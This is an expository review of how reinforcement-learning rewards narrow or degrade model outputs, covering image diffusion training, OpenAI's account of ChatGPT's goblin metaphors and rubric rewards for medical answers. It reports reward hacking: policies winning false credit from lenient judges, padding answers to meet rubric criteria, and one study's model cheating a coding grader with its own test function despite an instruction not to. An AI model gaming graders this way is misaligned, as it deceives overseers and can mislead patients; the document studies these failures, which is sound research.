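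A win rate is the share of the batch that a picture outscores. A picture that beats 90 per cent of the batch on legibility but only 20 and 30 per cent on the other two measures has an uncertainty of 0.65. GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the tenth of pictures with the highest uncertainty. Policy updates still use only the advantage from the text reward, so the other models affect training by determining which pictures are penalised.

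GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the two have drifted too far apart, or after a fixed number of steps. In addition, it multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so an exact duplicate gets no credit. Negative advantages stay as they are, so a bad picture cannot end up with a positive advantage, as it can with the bonus in DiverseGRPO.

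He and colleagues ran the same comparison with GenEval as the reward, which checks for the right objects, counts and positions. Neither comparison used HPSv3 in training.

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
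| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| The same, with KL penalty of 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The first three result columns come from training on text and the last three from training on GenEval. GARDO nearly matched unpenalised GRPO on the text and kept HPSv3 at its starting level. On GenEval it preserved more quality than GRPO but still finished below the starting model, so some of the trade-off remained. He and colleagues also list ImageReward and the aesthetic score as unseen measures, but GARDO uses those two models to choose which pictures to penalise, so HPSv3 and PickScore are fairer tests. In the third row, leaving out the division by the standard deviation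 was enough to recover a little quality and variety, which supports the earlier point about normalisation.

Replacing the reference model weakens the penalty over time. If every rollout were penalised and training reached the optimum before each replacement, the result after n stages would be proportional to ref × exp(n × r ÷ β), the same as dividing β by n. At β = 0.2, one stage gives a 62 to 38 split, and ten stages would give 99.3 to 0.7. GARDO penalises only some rollouts and rewards variety separately, so the formula does not describe it exactly. In its longer text run of 1,400 steps, accuracy reached 0.96, while HPSv3 fell to 9.51 and diversity to 21.03.

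### Reward, optimiser and the limits of the KL penalty

A reward model is clearly the cause of repetition when it scores one kind of picture above others that people like equally well. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes collapse in image models mainly to this bias and corrects the reward signal for it. But a perfectly accurate reward can also cause collapse if, for example, front views really are slightly better than profiles. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the policy is then optimising the objective correctly. A better optimiser would only reach the same narrow range of pictures sooner.

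The optimiser matters more when several kinds of image have equal rewards. Sinha and colleagues analyse a policy whose preferences follow the plain gradient of average reward. In their equation, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes a and b changes at a rate of p(a) × advantage(a) − p(b) × advantage(b). Suppose two good kinds have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and score 1, while a bad kind has a probability of 0.2 and scores 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good kinds have an advantage of 0.2, but their terms in the equation are 0.10 and 0.06. The more common kind therefore gains probability relative to the other, even though both score the same.

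Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards. If every outcome scores the same, all the advantages are zero and their equation predicts no movement. The growth equation that Liu and colleagues use also predicts that two equally rewarded kinds keep their ratio, even when a worse kind is present. The two analyses assume different update rules, which suggests that drift between equally rewarded kinds depends on the optimiser. To look for the cause of a collapse, a developer can sort the starting model's pictures into kinds and compare their average scores. If the kind that later takes over already scored higher, the reward was pushing the model towards it.

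A KL penalty can preserve qualities that the starting model already had, but it is much less reliable at preserving variety. In the GARDO experiments, a penalty of 0.01 restored HPSv3 from 8.32 to 9.89 during text training. But if two kinds of picture are equally common under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.3, then with β at 0.02 the optimum produces the lower-scored kind only about once in 3.3 million pictures. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every option some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, but this guarantee has little practical value when the probability can be so small.

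Reversing the direction of the divergence helps somewhat. The usual penalty averages over pictures the policy generates, while the forward version averages over pictures the reference model generates, so it heavily penalizes a policy that stops producing one kind of picture. With the same two kinds and β = 0.02, the optimality condition in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives shares of 91 and 9 per cent, compared with 99.3 and 0.7 under the usual penalty. The minority's share is now roughly proportional to β divided by the reward gap, instead of falling exponentially as the gap grows, but a large enough gap still leaves almost none of the minority kind.

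Neither version pushes the policy to draw all kinds of picture equally often. If the starting model draws front views nine times as often as profiles and both score the same, the usual penalty preserves the nine-to-one ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards so that the optimal policy draws many kinds. By the formula, with β at 0.02, raising the reward for profiles by only 0.02 × log 9, or about 0.044, would produce an even split.

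The penalty can also keep a model from learning abilities that the starting model lacks. *SAGE* (2026) points out, for reasoning models, that the optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities, so an output that was very rare stays rare even when the reward favours it. He et al. saw a similar effect when they trained on pictures of one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The starting model drew the right number 1 per cent of the time. GRPO raised this to 9 per cent with a penalty of 0.04 and to 28 per cent with no penalty, and GARDO reached 38 per cent.

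## ChatGPT's goblins: a style reward that taught a verbal habit

A chatbot's style can narrow much as an image generator's pictures can. In November 2025, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was increasingly putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. A single such metaphor is harmless, but the repetition became annoying. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful writing style.

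ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added a system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described an enthusiastic, playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world and avoids taking weighty subjects too seriously. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward signal designed to encourage this personality. A goblin metaphor fits the description because it is playful and slightly strange, and the published parts of the prompt do not ask for varied metaphors.

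### Tracing the word to a reward

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

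GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions clustered in one personality, Nerdy. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other ChatGPT responses. If the model had picked up the habit from an internet trend, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly across personalities.

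The Nerdy prompt could have caused the clustering without any effect from training, because it invites whimsical language from any model. To investigate, OpenAI used outputs sampled during reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared how the reward signals scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

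Keeping the task fixed matters because some tasks, such as requests for fantasy stories, naturally produce both goblins and high scores. It also matches how GRPO compares responses within a group, although OpenAI does not name its training method. Looking at each reward separately helps too, because a small advantage for style is hard to see in a total that also reflects correctness. Repeated optimisation can still turn that advantage into a habit, as it does with image generators.

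The 76.2 per cent figure is the share of datasets that favoured the creature words, not how strongly they favoured them. It requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 favouring the words. If the words made no difference and each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more out of 21 would favour them about 1.3 per cent of the time. That is fairly strong evidence if OpenAI examined only this reward, but weaker if it searched through many rewards to find it.

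The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the word from that of the writing around it. Answers with goblins may have been livelier throughout, and the reward may have favoured the liveliness. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with a plain word, leave everything else unchanged and score the answer again. OpenAI reports no such test. It also doesn't say whether the scorer overrated creature metaphors or correctly recognised them as playful. If the scorer was correct, the fault was that the reward did not account for repetition of the same joke across many answers.

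### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned creatures without it. The company tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples with and without the prompt.

This pattern could arise if training raised the score of "goblin" by the same amount in every context. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities, so an equal increase in score multiplies the word's odds by the same factor everywhere. An increase of 2.3 multiplies the odds by about 10. Suppose the word's probability was 1 in 1,000 under the Nerdy prompt and 1 in 100,000 under other prompts. Both would rise about tenfold, to about 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and the word would still be much more common under the Nerdy prompt.

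The rise was far less even across ChatGPT's personalities in public use. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports OpenAI figures showing that, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881 per cent under Nerdy, 737 per cent under Quirky and 265 per cent under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures compare finished models, whereas the near-equal rise comes from samples taken during training. Training for the terser personalities may have counteracted the habit.

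OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures, so creatures appear in more rollouts. Developers then reuse some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers token by token. The model learns to mention creatures along with everything else in those answers, and its next rollouts contain more of them. If that model serves as the reference for a KL penalty, the penalty will also preserve the habit.

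Some evidence suggests that this happened. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. But its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI does not report training a version without the contaminated examples, which would have shown how much the loop contributed.

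### Four repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The model still had the habit, because its weights had not changed and OpenAI had removed only the prompt that most often triggered it. If former Nerdy users then saw goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, the total would fall by about 66 per cent.

Removing the reward that favoured creatures dealt with the original cause, but only for later training. OpenAI also filtered out training data containing creature words, which should interrupt the feedback loop. A word filter can also discard good examples, and when OpenAI checked "frog", most uses were legitimate.

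These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI employees noticed it mentioning goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, so the company added an instruction to the Codex prompt: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless clearly relevant to the user's query. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* calls this a workaround, and PC Gamer calls it a band aid. For users who want the creatures back, OpenAI published a command that launches Codex without the instruction, which makes sense only if the tendency is still in the weights.

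The account ends with GPT-5.5, so it does not cover any model trained entirely after the reward was removed. The drop measured in GPT-5.4 followed a fix for the symptom. OpenAI reports no comparable result for the two fixes aimed at the cause and its spread.

### How far outsiders can check the story

OpenAI investigated its own model, and outsiders cannot rerun the audit without its rewards and rollouts. The figures in its text are also relative changes and shares, so a rise of 175 per cent could mean going from 4 mentions in a million responses to 11, or from 4 in a thousand to 11. The shares do limit how common the mentions could have been outside the Nerdy personality. Even if every Nerdy response had mentioned a goblin exactly once, the rate in the rest of ChatGPT would have been about 1.3 per cent.

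Evidence of the habit also comes from outside OpenAI. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people spotted the Codex instruction before OpenAI explained it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* quotes users of OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, who said that GPT-5.5 kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins".

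The LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later*, published shortly before OpenAI's account, found very little sign of the habit in an outside test. The author asked five GPT models short questions, ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence against training rewards as the explanation and leaned towards coding personas instead.

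The questions were poorly suited to finding the model's habit of using creatures as metaphors while explaining something else. The sample was also small. If a model mentions goblins in 1 per cent of its answers, ten answers will contain none about 90 per cent of the time. The test does show that the model had not acquired a general preference for the word.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the spread under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned small open-weight models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, using different system prompts, one of which was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They measured how often the models mentioned goblins under the training prompt and under others. Models trained with the Nerdy sentence showed the habit mostly under that prompt, where their rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher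 than the average under the other prompts.

Earlier training changed the result. The table gives averages over three system prompts used for the later training.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the later training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a specific system prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a specific one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

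The last row fits OpenAI's feedback loop. If goblin answers enter general fine-tuning data, which has no Nerdy prompt, the habit becomes part of the model's ordinary behaviour, and later training under a special prompt no longer confines it to that prompt. The second row is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the style transferred directly from Nerdy training, but the experiment taught the word by imitation, while OpenAI's model learned it through reinforcement learning.

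In a separate experiment that did use reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on coding problems whose grader it could trick by supplying its own test function. The model cheated on 49.8 per cent of problems under the training prompt and 53.6 per cent under a prompt with an instruction not to cheat. Cheating a grader is very different from using a figure of speech, but the result is a reason to doubt that an instruction like the one in Codex can fully suppress a behaviour that training has rewarded.

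Their remedy is a KL penalty that applies only when the special prompt is absent, so the policy can change under the training prompt but is penalised for changing its default behaviour. They tested it on a goblin habit taught under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which normally spread widely to other prompts. In Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0 to 61.0 per cent. A penalty of this kind might have kept ChatGPT's goblins within the Nerdy personality, but users of that personality would still have seen them often.

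### Rewarding playfulness without a favourite joke

OpenAI removed the faulty reward signal and does not describe a replacement. The simplest addition to a reward for playfulness would be a ban on creature words, but this would only stop a habit that someone had already noticed, and the policy could start overusing another playful theme, such as pirates.

Giving every playful answer the same credit would remove the advantage of goblins over other jokes. Goblin jokes would still score higher than answers with no joke, and they are easy to make because a goblin can stand for almost any fault. A better criterion would reward a joke only if it depends on the subject. In a bug report, a comparison would get full credit if it drew on how that particular bug behaves, and none if it would work equally well in any other report. This criterion is harder to apply, and a policy could still learn a single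 formula for making jokes look specific.

The more direct solution is to measure repetition across prompts. A score for one answer cannot detect repetition, and measuring it within a group of rollouts for one prompt could backfire. If only one of 16 answers mentioned a goblin, a rarity bonus like DiverseGRPO's would favour that answer, because the goblin is rare in the group and its repetition shows only across thousands of prompts.

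For example, a reward could divide the credit for a joke by the ratio of its central image's current frequency to its frequency when training began. Suppose a goblin joke earns 0.22 and other jokes earn 0.20. Once goblins are 10 per cent more common, their credit falls to 0.22 ÷ 1.1 = 0.20, the same as for other jokes. If they become five times as common, their credit falls to 0.044 and training favours other jokes.

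The numbers are invented. A real version of the reward would have to group similar images together, because counting exact words would let the policy switch from goblins to gremlins. It would also have to ignore literal uses, such as a frog in a biology answer. The baseline would have to come from a model without the habit. If OpenAI had measured GPT-5.5 against a starting model already fine-tuned on goblin-filled answers, the existing goblins would have counted as normal.

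## Medical and scientific answers: rubrics that reward adding more

OpenAI's reward for playfulness led ChatGPT to overuse one kind of metaphor. No single phrase can satisfy a rubric for a medical or scientific question, because the rubric contains dozens of criteria. But most of these criteria ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a warning or a list of symptoms, so a policy can raise its score by mentioning more facts, even without access to the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on such rubrics and found that the answers met more of the criteria as they grew longer and less accurate. They also measured how much of the damage came from judge error and how much remained when the judge was good.

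### One policy, two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. According to *RubricHub* (2026), its medical questions average more than 30 criteria each. The judge received the rubric during training, but the model being trained received only the question.

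Each domain had two runs that differed only in the training judge, with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in one and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) in the other. To choose the judges, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1 per cent of verdicts in both domains. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9 per cent in medicine and 75.8 per cent in science, and most of its wrong verdicts were too generous. It is much cheaper to run, which is partly why developers use judges of this kind.

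The panel scored the answers with the rubric to expose judge error. It also compared the trained and untrained models without using the rubric, to look for gaps in the rubric. It never supplied a training reward.

### Credit for criteria the answers did not meet

To measure judge error during training, Mahmoud and colleagues scored answers to 300 test prompts every 25 steps. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is

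weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 30 per cent. The measure counts only new credits, so it leaves out errors the judge was already making about the untrained model's answers.

| Training judge | Domain | Exploitation rate | Growth in answer length |
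|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | stayed at 15–21% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | stayed at 19–28% | 1.6 times |

By the end of the weak-judge medical run, about two thirds of the newly credited weight went to criteria that the entire panel considered unmet. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained in the same way, this share also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel but were no less prone to gaining false credit.

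The exploitation rate can rise without the judge making more errors. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria, four of them wrongly, and later newly credits six, again four of them wrongly, the rate rises from 40 to 67 per cent only because genuine progress has slowed. In medicine, the scores show more than a slowdown in genuine progress. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end of the run, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, stayed near that level until step 350 and then slipped to 0.36.

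HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The weak-judge policy rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200 and fell back to 27.7 by step 450. The strong-judge policy peaked at 31.9 and finished at 31.6. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the weak-judge policy lost 25 per cent of its gain, but the scores in their table work out to 19 per cent. Either way, that policy finished well above its starting point on this test, although some of the training with the weak judge was wasted.

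### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three groups of similar size. One criterion from their data can illustrate all three. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to haemodilution (diluted blood). The answers below are made up.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0 per cent).** The answer says that plasma increases more than red cells but never mentions haemodilution. The judge accepts half of the requirement as the whole.
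- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6 per cent).** The answer says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy and usually harmless. The judge infers the mechanism, although the answer never gives it.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4 per cent).** The answer says that blood volume changes during pregnancy. The judge credits it for being on the right topic.

The grading instructions required every judge to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, except for lists introduced by phrases such as "for example". GPT-4o-mini evidently didn't apply this rule reliably. It wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B did, but the proportions of the three kinds of wrong credit were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the vague or incomplete statements that both judges sometimes accepted from the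 start, rather than learned a new exploit.

However, the classification is based on the assumption that the panel was right. GPT-5.4, a panel member, was instructed to explain why the training judge "was fooled" in each case, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. If the panel had been wrong about a case, GPT-5.4 would still have explained the judge's supposed mistake.

Such cases may be common in the strong-judge runs. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain, using answers from older GPT-4 models. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally and has a maximum of 100. In medicine, the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The strong judge was as good as the panel by this test, so some of its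 15 to 28 per cent of "wrong" credits may be reasonable disagreements. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections, but that assumes those rejections are correct.

### Using the policy's own probabilities to decide when to stop

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which shows how far the policy has learned to answer as if it had read the rubric. At each checkpoint they put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and sample ten answers to each test question. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

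gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

If the average log-probability per token is −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, the gap is −0.30. Since exp(−0.30) is about 0.74, a typical token is 26 per cent less probable without the rubric. If training closes the gap to −0.15, the difference falls to 14 per cent. A gap of zero would mean that the rubric does not change the average log-probability the policy assigns to these answers.

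Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's rubric score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the checkpoint that the panel scored highest. The training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so a developer relying on it would not have stopped any run early.

The signal depends on the policy continuing to write good answers when it has the rubric. If those answers got worse, the gap could close for that reason alone. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the weak-judge runs, and the panel's scores for the rubric-guided answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science.

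Stopping at the right time brought only a small benefit. Across the three policy sizes in the weak-judge medical setting, the checkpoint with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13 panel points below the best checkpoint, while the one chosen by the training judge's score was 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. The gap also measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, including the rubric's omissions. In both strong-judge runs, the gap kept closing until near the end of training, so it did not reveal the problem that the panel found when it evaluated the answers without the rubric.

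### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. Its preference reversed in this way on 304 of the 432 prompts where neither form of judging ended in a tie.

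The judges without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7. The last column of the table shows how the scores changed when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
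| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved on the medical test prompts. Overall, each of the three panel models preferred the untrained model on at least 68 per cent of prompts.

The stronger training judge made far fewer errors and reduced the damage, but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall mark fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons made without the rubric.

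### Why adding more pays

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, made up 90.2 per cent of the weight. They cover specific facts, lists, safety disclaimers and style. Absence criteria, which require an answer to avoid errors and other faults, made up 8.6 per cent, and the remaining 1.1 per cent fitted neither class. Faults are harder to list in advance than facts, as were the pitfalls in the earlier medical rubrics.

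*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), which shares several authors with the Scale AI study, had already noted the imbalance. In its example, the rubric for a question about testing a reaction for carbon dioxide rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, so an answer that adds an irrelevant remark about the solubility of calcium carbonate still gets a full score.

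Extra material can also raise the score. Suppose a user asks whether allergies cause coughing and which medicine would help, and a rubric scores the answer on ten criteria with a weight of 1 each. Nine criteria are for mentioning specific content, such as post-nasal drip, antihistamines and when to see a doctor, and the tenth is for making no false statements.

| Answer | Content criteria met | False statements | Score | GRPO advantage |
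|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.34 |
| Long | 7 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.27 |
| Very long | 8 | 5 | 0.8 | +1.07 |

The long answer loses one point for its false statement and gains three for the added content. The very long answer makes four more errors but loses no more points for them, because it has already failed the tenth criterion. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConRub-Med* that yes-or-no scoring gives an incorrect statement the same zero as a missing one, so guessing cannot lower the policy's score on a content criterion.

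The policy has to answer without the rubric, which encourages guessing. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the untrained medical model's prompt, the panel scored its answers at 0.75. Without the rubric, the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38. The untrained model could therefore already write most of what the rubrics required when it was given the list of points. Without that list, covering more topics is an easy way to include more of the points.

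The changes during training fit this account. In the strong-judge medical run, average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy met 42.5 per cent of presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. These are among the easiest criteria to meet, since advice to consult a doctor suits almost any medical question. On criteria for specific factual statements, which carried about half of the total weight, the share met rose only from 21.1 to 33.7 per cent.

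Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same model on the same medical data and published its answer to a real question about allergies and coughing. The trained policy answers, signs off as "Qwen", adds a list of emergency symptoms, signs off again and then starts a longer version of the same answer. It recommends the antihistamine cetirizine in four lists. In a physics problem, a policy trained in the same way correctly finds that the work done is 2π, then adds a verification step that wrongly claims the force field is conservative, which would make the work zero. It explains the contradiction away and keeps the right answer. A rubric that mainly checks for the right steps and result may not penalise the false verification.

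### How strong the evidence for the cause is

The Scale AI study relied on correlations across 500 prompts and eight checkpoints to link the balance of the rubrics to the damage, and did not test the link by changing that balance. Mahmoud and colleagues first subtracted each prompt's average, since hard prompts tend to have both lower rubric scores and more errors, which would hide the pattern. After this correction, meeting more presence criteria correlated with longer answers (0.53), while meeting absence criteria did not (−0.01). But answer length and presence scores both rise during training, so they would correlate even after the correction and even if neither affected the other.

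The correlations also suggest that the policy's individual claims did not become less reliable. In a smaller analysis of 200 prompts, meeting presence criteria correlated with the number of incorrect claims (0.20), but not with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01). The instructions for judging factual correctness base the score on the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two errors and a 3 for three or four. If 5 per cent of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error and an answer with 60 contains three, so tripling the number of claims would lower the score from 5 to 3 with no change in reliability. Much of the fall in correctness may therefore result from greater length, although the extra errors still matter to a patient, who may act on any of them.

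Later studies tested interventions that the earlier work had not. Ryu and colleagues tried two simple corrections to the RubricHub medical rubrics. The first increased the weights of the absence criteria. The second added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring the whole answer to be necessary and factually correct. GPT-5.4 compared the trained models' answers with the untrained model's, using the Scale AI study's instructions for judging without a rubric.

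| Reward during training | Wins against the untrained model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubrics | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 |

The untrained model's answers averaged 2,432 characters. If the small weight of absence criteria were the main cause, increasing it should have helped more than this. The invented allergy rubric suggests why a larger weight may not help more. Giving the tenth criterion a weight of 3 would raise the short answer to 0.58, level with the long one, but the very long answer would still lead with 0.67. If every rollout in a group contained an error, the criterion would add zero to all their scores, so no weight would make the policy prefer the answer with the fewest errors. A single verdict on the whole answer is too coarse a penalty for errors that accumulate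 sentence by sentence, and Ryu and colleagues had more success when they scored sentences individually.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed important one. In its experiments, which also used RubricHub's medical rubrics, training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria include whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. The second score fell in all three training runs, so the Scale AI result in medicine is unlikely to be an accident of a single run.

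The same study tested the reward by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3. Because the edits were deliberate, these results are causal evidence of what raises or lowers the reward, but they do not prove that the policy learned to exploit those particular edits.

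The score on the physicians' criteria recovered from 26.0 to 34.9 when the study kept the wording of every criterion but required groups of them to be met together, and to 36.7 when the judge gave one mark for the whole list. The weighted sum therefore explains part of the loss, but more than 60 per cent remained under both methods. Gaps in the rubrics could account for some of that, since the study notes that no criterion forbade burying a decision under unrequested material. Length alone explains little, because a version with answers 42 per cent shorter scored 27.1, almost as low as the original.

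### Judges without a rubric have preferences too

The finding that the trained answers were worse depends on judges that had instructions but no rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to score conciseness and relevance as separate qualities, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they target the same fault the study was designed to detect.

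Without such instructions, model judges often favour longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that judges of medical answers generally did so, with a doubling of length associated with a 0.59-point higher rubric score. A general dislike of long answers is therefore unlikely to explain the preference for the untrained model. The instructions may have produced that preference, or the trained answers may have become long enough, or wrong often enough, to outweigh the usual preference for length.

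The wording of the instructions can reverse the result. Ryu and colleagues compared one of their trained policies with the untrained model under two sets of instructions. The trained policy won 20.7 per cent of comparisons under the Scale AI wording and 88.6 per cent under the other. Its reward included a penalty for unnecessary content, and they did not repeat the test with the ordinary rubric reward. The 78.4 per cent in the Scale AI study might be much lower under other instructions, but no one has reported that comparison.

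The evidence that rubric training made answers worse is much stronger for medicine than for science, where the result depends heavily on the choice of judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges who were not shown a rubric compared the untrained model with policies trained on ordinary rubric rewards. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 65.7 and 93.6 per cent of the pairs they decided. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 1.2 per cent of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3 per cent.

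The HealthBench comparison provides some further support, although the reversal was much weaker than on the RubricHub prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model on 57 per cent of questions (407 of the 718 where neither form of judging ended in a tie). With HealthBench's own rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 68 per cent.

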